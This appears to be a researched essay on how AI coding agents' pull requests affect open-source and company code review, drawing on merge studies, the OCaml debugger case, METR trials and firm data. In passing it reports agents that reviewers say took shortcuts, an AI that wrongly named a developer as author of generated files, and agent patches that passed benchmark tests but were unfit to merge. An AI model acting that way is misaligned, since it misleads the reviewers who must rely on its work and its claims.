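Agents' unmerged pull requests tend to be somewhat larger than their merged ones. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) compared the two groups across 33,596 pull requests and reported the differences as Cliff's delta. The value of 0.17 for changed lines means that in a random pair of one unmerged and one merged pull request, the unmerged one is larger 58.5% of the time, counting ties as half. For the number of files, the figure is 55%. Guessing would give 50%, so size is a poor predictor of whether any single pull request will be merged.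 Failed automatic checks are a slightly better predictor, at 62%.

The regression in the same paper suggests an even weaker link. An extra 10,000 lines lower the odds of merging by only about 3% when failed checks and review activity are held constant. But the model gives every extra line the same effect, so a few very large changes, perhaps full of generated files, could hide a stronger pattern among ordinary ones.

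Ehsani and colleagues also read a sample of rejected pull requests to find out why they failed. Of the 562 they could still open, 228 had closed without a meaningful response from a person, 142 duplicated existing work, and 99 failed the project's automatic checks. One maintainer complained about size: "This is a LOT to review, would really prefer smaller granular PRs." Size may also explain some of the 228 that got no response, since a volunteer who sees 3,000 lines may never start reading. We can't tell from the pull request records, because reviewers who give up don't usually leave a comment saying so.

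At MSR (2026), a conference on mining software repositories, Destefanis and colleagues presented *The Dose Makes the Agent*, which treats the size of a change as a dose and looks for its effects on merging and on friction during review. According to Farrag, they found a negative relation for every agent. That consistency makes it less likely that a pattern in the pooled data comes from a single agent that writes long changes and has many of them rejected.

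Larger changes also cause trouble after approval. *AgenticFlict* (2026) finds that agents' larger pull requests are more prone to merge conflicts, in which two changes alter the same part of the code and someone has to reconcile them. The longer a change spends in review, the more time other people have to alter the same files.

*When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) finds that larger changes put a heavier burden on reviewers, but that merging correlated most strongly with whether the pull request received any review. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) finds that the useful predictors of merging depend on the agent. Size and the number of commits matter most for GitHub's Copilot, while review and discussion matter more for Cognition's Devin.

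The number of commits is a particularly unreliable measure of size. Each additional commit was associated with about double the odds of merging for Copilot and 7% lower odds for Devin. Pham and Ghaleb pooled all the agents and found 5% lower odds. An extra commit can add code to read, but it can also contain a fix the reviewer asked for.

### How much effort larger changes take

The bottleneck argument is about review effort, which merge outcomes don't measure. Dao and colleagues estimated effort for 33,707 agent pull requests by counting the reviews and comments on each, and they classed the top fifth as high-effort. This count correlated with pull request size at about 0.6, a much stronger link than the 2022 study found between size and time to merge.

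At the other extreme, projects merged 28.3% of the pull requests within a minute. These had a median of 68 changed lines, compared with 104 for the rest, and were less likely to touch important configuration files. Nobody can open, read and approve 68 lines of unfamiliar code in under a minute, so either someone checked these changes before opening the pull request or nobody checked them. Almost all of the instant merges came from Codex. They made up 42.9% of its pull requests, compared with 1% of Devin's and 0.1% of Copilot's, so they probably reflect how people use Codex more than how easy its code is to review.

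The minority of pull requests that take a lot of effort to review is fairly predictable. Dao and colleagues trained a model on facts available when a pull request opens, such as its size and the types of file it touches. If a project flagged the fifth of its pull requests that the model ranked highest, it would catch 69% of the high-effort ones. Models based on the description's text did much worse. Given one high-effort and one ordinary pull request from a later period, the full model ranked the high-effort one higher about 96% of the time, and size alone did so 93% of the time.

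Size alone did much worse on unfamiliar repositories, where it ranked the pair correctly only 65% of the time, compared with 83% for the full model. A 300-line change may be routine in one project but alarming in another, so a team that wants to flag changes for extra attention should base a size limit on its own history and also look at which files a change touches.

Some of the paper's results suggest that review effort rises steeply with size. Among pull requests under 51 lines, only about 1% of those ranked riskiest by size alone turned out to need a lot of review effort. The share was 7% for changes of 51 to 124 lines and 33% for changes of 124 to 324 lines.

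This looks like the pattern in the cost model for splitting changes, where review effort grows faster than the size of the change, but it isn't good evidence for that pattern. "Costly" here means receiving more than a fixed number of comments. If reviewers left one comment for every 30 lines, effort per line would be constant, but no short change would exceed the limit and nearly every long one would. Comments are also an imperfect measure of effort, because a reviewer can spend an afternoon on a difficult change and leave only a brief approval. Showing that effort per line grows would require recording how long reviewers spend on changes of different sizes and how many faults they find.

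### Size or difficulty

Large changes usually come from harder tasks, which makes all of these correlations difficult to interpret. In the data that Ehsani and colleagues used, projects merged 84% of agents' documentation changes but only 55% of their performance improvements. If the documentation changes averaged 30 lines and the performance improvements 300, larger changes would be merged less often even if no reviewer cared about length. Splitting a performance improvement into ten pieces would not make it work.

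The choice of agent also makes it hard to isolate the effect of size. Projects merged 82.6% of the pull requests from Codex but only 51% of those from the other four agents combined. If people tend to give Codex smaller jobs, or check its work before opening a pull request, small changes will be merged more often for reasons unrelated to their size. Review can also make a diff longer, for example when a reviewer asks for more tests.

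A rejection may not mean that the code was faulty. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, examined 353 rejected pull requests by agents and found a clear agent failure in only 35.7%. Another 31.2% were closed for workflow reasons, such as duplication or inactivity, and the rest showed no visible reason. Studies that relate size to rejection are therefore partly measuring how projects manage their backlogs.

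An experiment can separate these explanations. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which Singh and colleagues asked 385 developers whether to accept a proposed code revision. The researchers varied the code's complexity and whether a label named a human or an AI as the author. Developers accepted more of the incorrect revisions when the code was more complex, but the label had no clear effect.

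The researchers chose the level of complexity, so the difference can't come from the kind of people who submit complex code. But complexity isn't the same as length, and judging one short revision is easier than reviewing a whole pull request. If long diffs have the same effect, reviewers will let more faults through as changes grow, and some large changes will get merged because they are hard to understand. Merge rates would then make the review of large changes look more successful than it is. A direct test would give one change with known faults whole to some reviewers and in pieces to others, then compare the time they spent and the faults they found.

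### What reviewers want from AI-written changes

An agent's diff may take more effort to check than a person's diff of the same length. In October 2026, Rahman and colleagues reported a survey in which 239 practitioners in 31 countries answered matching questions about pull requests written by people and by AI. About 65% said they started with less trust in the AI-written ones, and 61% that they needed more evidence before approving them.

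Respondents also relied on different evidence when reviewing AI-written changes. For an AI-written change, 55.2% said their own reasoning through the critical cases could be sufficient evidence for approval, compared with 28.5% for a human-written one. Fewer accepted test coverage as sufficient for AI-written changes. Respondents gave higher priority to inspecting the tests and running the code themselves, and they were more likely to rewrite part of a change to check difficult logic. These checks take time, and a reviewer who rewrites part of the code does some of the work the agent was supposed to save.

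Respondents put less weight on the author's track record and knowledge of that part of the program, and more on the prompt writer's expertise and whether the change was limited in size. This is reasonable, because a reviewer who trusts a colleague can skim the routine parts of a long diff and concentrate on the risky ones. Without that trust, the reviewer has to read more of the diff closely, so each extra line adds more work.

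Of the respondents, 43.9% said they would block an AI-written change if they still had some doubt at the end of a review, while 19.4% said they would block a human-written one. If reviewers act this way, a large change by an agent is especially likely to be blocked, because reviewers have more code to be unsure about.

In practice, however, reviewers may not demand much more evidence from agents. The survey asked people to compare the two kinds of change directly, which encourages them to report a difference, and the AI label made no clear difference in the experiment by Singh and colleagues. Peralta and colleagues found that 79% of 364 merged pull requests by agents had no visible request for changes or correction by a reviewer. Some of those reviewers may have read the code carefully and found nothing wrong, but the figure would probably be lower if reviewers demanded much more evidence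 from agents.

The survey is more convincing on why reviewers might hesitate. Unclear ownership was a prominent reason to pause a review for 29.3% of respondents when the change was AI-written, compared with 14.6% when it was human-written. In written answers, respondents said plausible-looking code is hard to validate when they lack reliable context about the project and no person is accountable for the change.

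## When one person generates and another must check

The break-even condition assumed that whoever hands work to an agent also checks and repairs the result. If somebody else does the checking, the author can save time even when the change takes more work overall than it is worth.

Suppose a stranger asks an agent to fix bugs in an open-source project, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. The stranger spends six minutes on each of ten pull requests and submits them without reading the code. A maintainer, one of the people who decide what the project merges, takes an hour to review each and finds only one worth merging. That fix took one hour of the stranger's time and ten hours of the maintainer's. If the maintainer could have fixed the bug alone in three hours, the project has lost seven hours of the maintainer's time.

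The stranger could have read all ten diffs first and sent only the good one. The total time would probably be no lower, since a stranger knows the code less well, but the stranger would spend most of it. Someone who expects to spend those hours is unlikely to ask for ten fixes.

This problem is milder among colleagues at a company, because they review each other's work and share a manager who can see how much time goes into both writing and reviewing the code. An open-source maintainer may never hear again from the stranger who submitted the code.

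### What a long patch used to show

Maintainers used to treat a long patch, or proposed change, as a sign of effort. Writing 1,000 lines by hand took days, so the author had probably learned how the program worked and cared enough to answer questions about it. Wiles (2026), in *Open Source Maintainership in an LLM world*, calls that effort a "natural gating mechanism" because it kept many careless changes from being submitted.

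Andrew Lamb, who helps maintain the database query engine Apache DataFusion, used to feel that the project owed a review to anyone who had made the effort to learn its code and prepare a change. *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* (Lamb, 2026) explains why that approach stopped working. DataFusion had about 300 open pull requests in the summer of 2026 and 500 by mid-October, and one account opened 12 in under three hours. Lamb concluded that most of the new pull requests came from short prompts, probably with little or no human checking.

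Long explanations have lost their value as a signal too. In an earlier post, *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects* (2026), Lamb complained of long descriptions that cover the code in detail but barely mention the problem it solves. Contributors often replied to review comments within minutes with what looked like unedited AI answers. Lamb can prompt an agent directly, so a contributor who only passes messages to one adds work and no knowledge. A maintainer of the package collection for the OCaml programming language describes a similar loss in *A Proposal for Voluntary AI Disclosure in OCaml Code*. Maintainers used to browse a new package's source for signs of care, but generated packages all come with "confidently verbose reams of text".

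This also hurts newcomers who do put in the effort. In *Our AI policy vs code of conduct and vs reality*, a forum thread at the compiler project LLVM, one programmer cited a pull request with more than 100 comments as a sign that AI contributions would burn out reviewers. The pull request's author, a recent graduate, replied that they had spent days planning it and had heavily edited the AI's first draft. A reviewer could hardly have known that from the diff. One of the busiest reviewers of Clang, LLVM's C and C++ compiler, wrote that newcomers who work without AI are now ignored or get much worse reviews, because reviewers lump them in with newcomers who use it.

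### The OCaml pull request

Joel Reymont wanted to debug OCaml programs on a Mac. A debugger pauses a running program so that a programmer can inspect its variables. To do this, it needs a map from the machine code back to the source, which compilers usually write in a standard format called DWARF. OCaml supplied too little of this information for Reymont's needs. OxCaml, the trading firm Jane Street's version of the language, had better support, but Reymont ran into package problems with it.

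In mid-November 2025, Reymont announced on OCaml's forum that a change adding DWARF support was almost ready. In the thread, *Artisanal Coding Is Dead, Long Live Artisanal Coding!*, he called it an experiment to see how far he could push AI and described the set of changes as "massive". One commenter advised him to present the work to people who knew the compiler before spending more time on it. Another was a developer whose group was already building DWARF support for OxCaml and two popular debuggers, and hoped to bring it to OCaml the next year. The developer invited Reymont to help. Reymont already had the impression that OCaml's maintainers opposed his change.

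Reymont had Claude Code write most of the code and Codex review it, and Claude fixed what Codex found. When Claude kept getting stuck near the end, Codex wrote the last tenth. Reymont reported in *Native debugging for macOS (written by Claude, mostly)* that he wrote none of the more than 13,000 lines himself, but spent several days directing the agents and stopping them from taking shortcuts.

Reymont asked for thorough tests that fitted OCaml's existing test suite and reported that they all passed. An early commit described its DWARF tests as minimal. These tests compiled programs with debugging turned on and checked that the programs ran correctly, but a program can run correctly while the debugger shows the wrong variable. Later versions may have tested more.

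Some of the files named Mark Shinwell, a Jane Street developer who works on OxCaml, as their author. When people asked why, Reymont answered, "Beats me. AI decided to do so and I didn't question it" (quoted in stein, 2025). Another developer thought the change looked largely copied from OxCaml, down to the same missing features. Reymont had an AI compare the two, and it reported substantial differences. That comparison does little to settle the matter, because it is also AI output that somebody has to check.

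Gabriel Scherer, an OCaml maintainer, closed the pull request. 21CTO's *Why OCaml Maintainers Rejected a 13,000‑Line AI‑Generated Pull Request* gives the fullest list of his reasons, though second-hand. The project had too few reviewers for a change that long, nobody had discussed the design beforehand, and no maintainer was willing to take on the work. The attribution to Shinwell raised legal questions, the code might be a burden to maintain for years, and the OxCaml developers were already working on the same feature.

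### How much of the refusal was about size

Of these reasons, only the shortage of reviewers depends directly on the number of lines. Just reading 13,000 lines takes 43 hours at 0.2 minutes a line, the speed in the earlier worked example. Most people who review OCaml changes do so in their free time, according to a forum post in *Advantages of OCaml over Rust*, so the reading could take one volunteer months of evenings.

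A 50-line change with the wrong person's name on it would raise the same copyright question. It could also duplicate a colleague's work or follow a design that nobody wanted, although the maintainers would find that out much sooner. More code usually means more maintenance, but a comment from the project that Reymont quoted on the forum suggests that, for years before his pull request, the project had struggled to find a way to add the feature at "a reasonable maintenance burden".

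Splitting the change into 26 pieces of 500 lines would therefore have addressed at most one objection. The human version will also be long, as one of its developers warned in the same thread, and will take time to merge, so OCaml's reviewers will probably face a large diff whoever writes the feature. The case is better evidence that a large change needs willing reviewers and an agreed design than that 13,000 lines are impossible to merge.

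Reymont had sensible reasons for his approach. He had long wanted a debugger and now had one that met his needs. He said that he could follow and explain the code, and he asked people to bring him any problems. The projects he approached wanted a thorough discussion before anyone sent an implementation. He found this incompatible with his most efficient way of using AI, which was to give the agent a short request and steer it as it worked. If the code takes days to write, weeks of discussion become the slow step. A commenter on the maintainers' side, whom Reymont also quoted, described the two processes as incompatible without calling either one wrong, and admitted that OCaml had no clear policy on AI contributions.

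Reymont could keep using his debugger without anyone's approval, but the maintainers would have had to support the code for everyone. He then began building his own software, starting with a Lisp compiler, so that he would not have to bother anyone with his contributions.

### GDAL's failed experiment

GDAL is an open-source library that mapping programs use to read geographic data. The project had been trying out AI-written contributions, but on 12 April 2026 its developer Even Rouault told the mailing list that they could "close the experiment as a failure". He could no longer cope with the mental strain of reviewing such changes, and thought that people "aren't designed to be at the receiving end of LLM generated content". He planned to stop reviewing them and asked whether anyone else with merge rights wanted to try. If not, the project would have to revise its policy. In a reply, Javier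 (2026) called the old policy naive and the relationship between producer and reviewer "completely unbalanced".

Rouault's message has no count of pull requests, hours or bugs, so we can't tell from it whether GDAL gained or lost time overall. It does point to a problem with the formulas, which treat a reviewer's hour as a fixed quantity. Reviewers who find the work miserable may stop doing it. If one of two reviewers gives up, the project loses half its review capacity, and a queue that was barely manageable grows every day.

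### What reviewers say they do

Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked reviewers how they decide whether an AI-written pull request is worth their time in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* The numbers of respondents and countries match those in their *Plausible Is Not Enough*, so the two papers probably draw on one survey and are not independent evidence. They emailed developers from established open-source projects, some of which were known to receive agents' pull requests, and also advertised on LinkedIn. About 78% of the respondents had reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests.

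About 78% also said they had received more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common, and 58% called the increase moderate or significant. Low-effort AI submissions from newcomers were a problem for 61%, though a major one for only 26%.

Before starting a review, two-thirds of reviewers wanted the automatic tests to pass, 57% wanted a clear description, and 42% wanted evidence that a known person would maintain the code. The most common reason for putting off or skipping a review was a vague AI-generated description, which 65% chose. Very large, undivided changes and missing tests tied for second at 51%. So size mattered to reviewers, but somewhat less than not knowing what a change was for. They chose from a list the researchers supplied. The question covered only AI-written changes, and many reviewers might also put off a huge undivided change from a person.

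Rahman and colleagues use the term "reviewability debt" for the work that reviewers inherit when an author has not explained a change, tested it or taken responsibility for it. Passing the automatic tests removes little of this work. For example, 52% of respondents said they would probably accept a human-written refactor (a reorganisation of code that doesn't alter what it does) without further explanation if it passed the tests, compared with 20% for an AI-written one. The researchers treat this gap as an upper limit on the effect of AI authorship, because the question about AI always came second and was specifically about extra human explanation. For security-sensitive code, the figures were 8% and 5%.

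Records of actual reviews again show a smaller difference than the survey answers do. Zhong and colleagues, whom the paper cites, studied 278,790 review conversations and found that human reviewers went through 11.8% more review rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code. That figure excludes pull requests that reviewers never opened, which could account for much of the difference.

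### What projects have tried

Rahman and colleagues cite a count in which 118 of the 1,000 most-starred GitHub repositories had a policy on AI contributions. Of these policies, 78% allowed AI help, 74% required human involvement and 51% required disclosure.

Disclosure helps reviewers decide which changes to take on, which faults to look for, and when a long teaching comment would be wasted on a person who will paste it into an agent. It doesn't reduce the reading time. *AI usage* (2026), the policy of Google's benchmark library, requires contributors to disclose all AI use and bans fully autonomous bots. A disclosure rule turns away good work only if reviewers treat the label as a reason to stop reading. One participant in the LLVM thread objected that if reviewers ignore labeled changes, authors have a reason to leave the label off. Another thought that most people would tell the truth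 if asked, and that asking takes almost no effort. Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, found that authors had disclosed AI use in 14% of the pull requests that maintainers flagged as low-quality AI work. That sample probably leaves out many conscientious authors, whose work is less likely to get flagged.

Limits on volume make contributors choose what to send. DataFusion now allows contributors without merge rights three open pull requests each, not counting drafts. Moraes and Wolf (2026), in *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise*, promote a similar tool for projects on GitHub. Such a limit doesn't restrict the length of a change, so three diffs of 5,000 lines would still comply. It also holds back a careful contributor who has ten good fixes ready. Nor does it cap the total number of open pull requests, since anyone can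 open a new account and new people keep arriving. DataFusion's backlog was still growing in December.

Lamb had more success sending long changes back. One pull request began with more than 1,200 changed lines, and after several revisions the project merged 191 that showed the change in behaviour clearly. Another shrank from 1,526 added lines to 1,164 after Lamb repeatedly asked the author to read the generated comments and put them in their own words. These reductions still took reviewers several rounds. A strict size limit on submissions would avoid those rounds, but it would also exclude changes that make sense only as a whole. Automatic tests on incoming changes had been waiting more than seven hours to start on some days, so DataFusion now runs them entirely on the contributors' own computing allowance.

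When discussion comes before code, a maintainer can reject an unwanted feature after reading a few paragraphs. In *Rethinking the AI-Tool Use Policy for the agentic era*, a contributor to the programming language Mojo describes proposing a new way to hash data (turn it into short codes for quick lookup). The community discussed and accepted the proposal. A private prototype showed that the idea was feasible, and a series of pull requests followed between May 2024 and September 2025. That is a long time for someone whose agent can write the whole thing in a week, and people like Reymont may leave. Since agents can build prototypes quickly, a project could lose fewer such contributors by letting people bring a working version to the discussion, as long as nobody has to review its code yet.

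Some maintainers accept the request and discard the code. MacManus (2026), in *PRs NOT Welcome*, reports that tldraw and Flue refuse outside pull requests and have their own agents make the changes. The PyTorch maintainer ezyang, in *OSS code review, in the era of LLMs*, recommends a milder approach for changes that are sound but need routine corrections. The maintainer takes over the pull request, has an agent finish it, and merges it without waiting for the author. This removes the delays between review rounds, and maintainers know what instructions the agent received. They still have to check the result, and they pay for the agent. For a feature as large as Reymont's, checking would be about as much work for OCaml's maintainers as before. The project may also lose the contributor's insight, which matters most when a user has understood a subtle bug that an agent would only patch over.

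A ban spares reviewers from checking changes that honest contributors would have written with AI. In November 2026, the catalogue Open Source Says No listed 22 projects with bans, including the browser engine Servo and the photo manager Immich. Bans are hard to enforce because reviewers often can't tell AI-written code from a person's. In JF's forum thread *Rejecting AI-generated code*, one OCaml maintainer wrote that guessing who had used AI was exhausting and that they did not want to train for it.

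Bans also turn away more useful work as agents improve. Miguel de Icaza, who maintains the terminal library SwiftTerm, estimates that about 80% of its pull requests now involve AI. He writes in *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions* (2026) that the early AI fixes he saw patched symptoms and were not worth merging, but that over the past year they have mostly been landing "in the right ballpark". OCaml has since adopted a narrower rule that forbids low-effort code that contributors do not understand. This rule lets in people who used an agent carefully, but a maintainer may have to read part of the diff or question the author to find out whether they did.

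Newcomers are likely to lose the most from the stricter rules, since they have no track record. Ezyang advises giving each outside contributor one chance at a maintainer's attention and admits to "pulling up the ladder" on beginners, although they can now learn from agents. Afroz and colleagues, whom Rahman and colleagues cite, studied 294 repositories and found that projects merged one-time contributors' changes 18% less often than the researchers would otherwise have expected. Some of those changes were surely worthless. But open-source projects have traditionally found new reviewers among people who began with a small patch and got a patient answer, so a project that saves review time by ignoring beginners may end up with fewer reviewers.

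## What trials and company data show about time

Surveys of reviewers capture how review feels, and pull request records rarely show how long anyone worked. Some researchers have therefore timed programmers on individual tasks with and without AI, while others have followed whole companies before and after they adopted agents.

### METR's trial of early 2025

METR, a research group that tests what AI systems can do, ran the best-known trial. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), it recruited 16 programmers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. Each programmer listed real bugs to fix and features to add, and forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the programmer could use AI on that task. When AI was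 allowed, programmers could use any tool or none, and they mostly used Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

The programmers worked on 246 tasks, averaging two hours each. They reported how long they worked before opening the pull request and how long they spent afterwards on changes the reviewer wanted. The researchers then estimated the effect of AI on the total:

*change in time = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI forbidden) − 1*

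Tasks took an estimated 19% longer with AI. The confidence interval ran from 2% to 39% longer.

The programmers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had saved them 20%. Nobody had to use AI, so programmers who could tell when it would help should not have lost time overall. They seem to have used it on tasks where it slowed them down, and not to have noticed.

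To see where the time went, the researchers labelled 143 hours of screen recordings in steps of about ten seconds. When programmers could use AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for the AI, reading its output and sitting idle. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions.

Reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output took about 9% of their time. If that work had taken no time, the tasks would still have taken about 8% longer than without AI (1.19 × 0.91 = 1.08). Checking can therefore explain only part of the slowdown, and it wasn't the slowest step. The 9% may be too low, since a programmer wondering whether the AI's approach makes sense may look idle on a recording. The trial also counted only the hours of the pull request's author, so it missed any extra work for the reviewer.

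The setting was hard for AI. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards, and only 44% of the programmers had used Cursor before. The programmers also had far more context on the code than the model had. Someone who already knows where a fix belongs can write it quickly, which leaves an agent little time to save. Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five. They warned that later models might speed up the same people on the same projects.

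### The second trial

METR started another trial in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones, and reported results from more than 800 tasks the following February (METR, 2026). AI reduced the time per task by an estimated 18% for the returning programmers, with a confidence interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For the new programmers, the estimated reduction was 4%, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase.

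Both intervals include zero, so on these data alone AI might have saved nothing. METR thinks the true saving was probably larger, because the trial lost many of the people and tasks with the most to gain. More programmers than before refused to take part, since they would have had to do half their tasks without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made it easier to refuse. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand.

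Leaving out a few such tasks can hide most of the benefit. Suppose a programmer has eight tasks that take 5 hours each by hand and 4.5 with AI, plus two tasks that take 20 hours each by hand and 2 with AI. Across all ten tasks, AI cuts the total from 80 hours to 40. If the programmer submits only the eight ordinary tasks, the trial shows a saving of 10%. The bias in METR's data is probably much smaller than this, because only a minority of programmers and tasks seem to be missing.

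The measurements had other problems. Some programmers were less likely to finish a task when random assignment ruled out AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others worked on something else while an agent ran, and had trouble saying how long each task had taken. METR considers the data "only very weak evidence" about how much the gain had grown.

TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, reanalysed the data and estimated an average time saving of 6%. The saving was 12% on tasks where the programmers had predicted a substantial saving before the coin flip. They therefore seem to have had some ability to predict where AI would save time, which makes it more likely that AI would have helped a lot on the tasks they held back. The highest estimate for any one programmer was a 25% saving, but the highest of 57 noisy estimates is probably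 partly due to luck.

### Speed and value

Programmers report much larger gains than either trial measured. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and academics. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the median answer ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording.

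The gap between speed and value arises partly because people take on different work when it takes less time. Suppose a researcher uses AI to build a dashboard in one hour that would have taken 15 by hand. This saves 14 hours only if the researcher would have built the dashboard anyway. Otherwise, it adds an hour to the week, and the gain is whatever the dashboard is worth. Similarly, AI can produce a large diff full of unplanned features hundreds of times faster than a programmer could write it by hand and still leave the programmer with less free time.

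METR gives several reasons to distrust even the lower figures. In the 2025 trial, programmers overestimated the time AI saved them by about 40 percentage points. METR's own staff, who know that result well, reported the smallest gains in value of any group in the survey. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and those who did may have been unusually keen on AI. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in two or more answers. METR could look at public work by two of them and was confident both had overstated the gain.

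### What happened at whole firms

Even if agents save each programmer some time, a company may not finish more software, because the code still has to get through review, testing and release. Chen and Stratton (2026) studied this in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, using data from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams' work. The August 2026 version of the paper covers about 700,000 workers at 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026.

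Their method, staggered difference-in-differences, relies on firms having adopted agents at different times. Suppose one firm adopts agents in March and its monthly pull requests rise from 100 to 130 by the summer. At a similar firm that waits until autumn, they rise from 200 to 210 over the same months. That 5% growth suggests the first firm would have reached 105 without agents. The increase due to agents is then 25 pull requests, or about 24%.

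The calculation is valid only if both firms would otherwise have grown at the same rate. Chen and Stratton consider this plausible because the date of adoption depends heavily on how long a firm's security checks, legal approval and small pilots take. The assumption would be wrong if firms tended to buy agents just as they were starting a big project.

In the August version, firms that adopted agents added 30% more lines of code and opened 23% more pull requests. Chen and Stratton measured finished work mainly by counting resolved issues in Jira, a program many companies use to track tasks. A team resolves an issue once its code is running in the live product. The number of resolved issues rose slightly, but the change could have been chance, and the data ruled out an increase of more than 12%. The issues might have become larger, hiding a real gain, so the researchers used machine learning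 to predict how long each would take an engineer. The average predicted time didn't change.

Firms could also have benefited by doing the same work with fewer people. Chen and Stratton found no significant change in employment, but their estimate for engineers only rules out a fall of more than 13.8%, so they could have missed a smaller one.

Chen and Stratton updated the paper in November 2026. Woodruff's *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (2026) reports the new figures, which include data up to August. Software Architektur im Stream's *Produktivität mit KI* (2026), a German podcast episode, gives the same sample of 720,542 developers at 655 firms. Most of the August figures on review come from Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-written article about the paper.

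| Change after adopting agents | August version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Firms in the sample | 718 | 655 |
| Data up to | March 2026 | August 2026 |
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Resolved issues | No significant change | +13.7% (borderline) |
| Review time | +49% | +56.1% (time to approval) |
| Comments per pull request | +35% | +38.6% |

The November figures deserve more weight because they include five more months in which agents were improving quickly. The new estimate of the increase in finished work, 13.7%, is above the 12% that the August version ruled out. Either agents had begun to help firms finish more work, or the estimate depends a lot on which firms and months it covers. In percentage terms, finished work rose about a third as much as lines of code.

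Reviews became slower and bug reports per developer did not change significantly, so reviewers don't seem to have coped by approving changes without checking them. Woodruff had claimed in an essay that most teams approve changes with little real review and that their software breaks more often, but withdrew both claims after reading these results in the new version the next day. The results are reassuring but limited evidence about quality, because a count of bug reports doesn't show how serious the bugs were, some faults take months to appear, and firms that pay to track their engineering teams may be more careful than most.

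Chen and Stratton also estimate that firms moved people from writing to reviewing, with labour spent on coding falling by 22.7% and labour spent on review rising by 43.4%. Suppose a developer used to spend ten hours a week writing code and two reviewing it. At those rates, the developer would spend 2.3 fewer hours writing and 0.9 more reviewing, which frees 1.4 hours. Review time rises by a larger percentage, but the increase takes up less than half of the time saved on coding because the developer spent much less time on review to begin with.

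### Why reviews took longer

If agents had slowed review by producing huge diffs, the average pull request should have grown. According to Pipeline Mag, the August version found no significant change in size. Woodruff doesn't mention size, but the November figures are also consistent with little change. Lines rose by 44% and pull requests by 35.7%, so the average pull request had only about 6% more lines (1.44 ÷ 1.357 = 1.06).

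Jellyfish's *Better Code, or Just Bigger?* gives a larger figure from the company's own data. Going from no AI use to AI use on every coding day corresponded to an increase from 74.8 to 88.4 added lines per pull request, or 18.2%. The analysis compares companies and weeks with different levels of AI use, so part of the difference may have other causes. Even if AI caused all of it, a reviewer would have about 14 more lines to read per pull request. DX reported a larger increase, but the typical change was still short.

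More pull requests could also have slowed review by lengthening the queue. In the simplest queueing model, if reviewers were previously working at half capacity, a 35.7% rise in arrivals adds about 56% to the average time in review. The near-exact match with the November estimate is probably a coincidence, because firms also put more labour into review, which should have shortened the queue.

A longer queue also can't explain why reviewers requested changes more often. In the August version, the share of pull requests on which they did so rose from 13% to about 25%. In the November version, a change waited 59.9% longer for a reviewer to start, and the review itself took 58.5% longer.

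Most of the 58.5% increase in review time was probably waiting, for instance while an author made the requested changes and the reviewer did something else. Chen and Stratton estimate that the total labour spent on review rose by 43.4%. With 35.7% more pull requests, that is only about 6% more labour for each one. This comparison assumes that the 58.5% and 43.4% estimates cover the same reviews.

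The extra requests may occur because agents produce worse drafts. Chen and Stratton's model includes this possibility, and other evidence makes it plausible. METR's *Notes* describe a test in which maintainers judged pull requests that recent AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming problems. The pull requests had all passed the benchmark's automatic tests, but the maintainers would not have merged roughly half of them. Code that passes every test can therefore still need a lot of work after it reaches a reviewer.

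The other explanation is that firms made their rules stricter. One junior engineer told Chen and Stratton in an interview that AI-written commits had caused outages, and that the company then required a senior engineer to approve all AI-generated code. Only one person could approve code on that engineer's project, and that person looked at the work about once a week. A rule like this would increase delays and comments even if agents wrote code as well as people do.

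Bug reports don't show whether drafts got worse or reviewers became stricter. If drafts got worse and reviewers caught the extra faults, the number of bugs reaching customers could stay the same. If drafts were no worse and reviewers became stricter, we might expect fewer bugs per line, but the number per developer could still stay the same because each developer now produces more lines. A better test would give reviewers a mix of unlabeled human and AI drafts. If they requested more changes to the AI drafts, stricter rules for AI code couldn't be the reason.

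Whichever explanation is right, making pull requests smaller would not undo the increase in review time at these firms, because larger pull requests did not cause it. Smaller changes might still make reviews faster than before agents arrived. To remove the new delay, a firm would need more people who can approve drafts, or drafts with fewer faults. Finding those people may be difficult, since 82.8% of the reviews in the November data came from someone who already knew the code.

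### From lines of code to released software

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, studies individual programmers on GitHub. The figures below come from the version of 27 May 2026, which covers more than 100,000 developers. Pipeline Mag reports that a later version covers more than 500,000 developers and finds larger effects on commits and projects, but the same 30% increase in releases.

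They combined public GitHub activity with Microsoft's records of who used which AI tools. They estimated what each new user would have done without AI by matching them with someone who had been similarly active in the same week one year earlier. Developers who hadn't adopted the tool in the current year would have been a poor comparison because many were privately using another AI tool. The match covered 12 weeks of earlier activity, which reduces the risk of crediting AI for a burst of work that had already begun.

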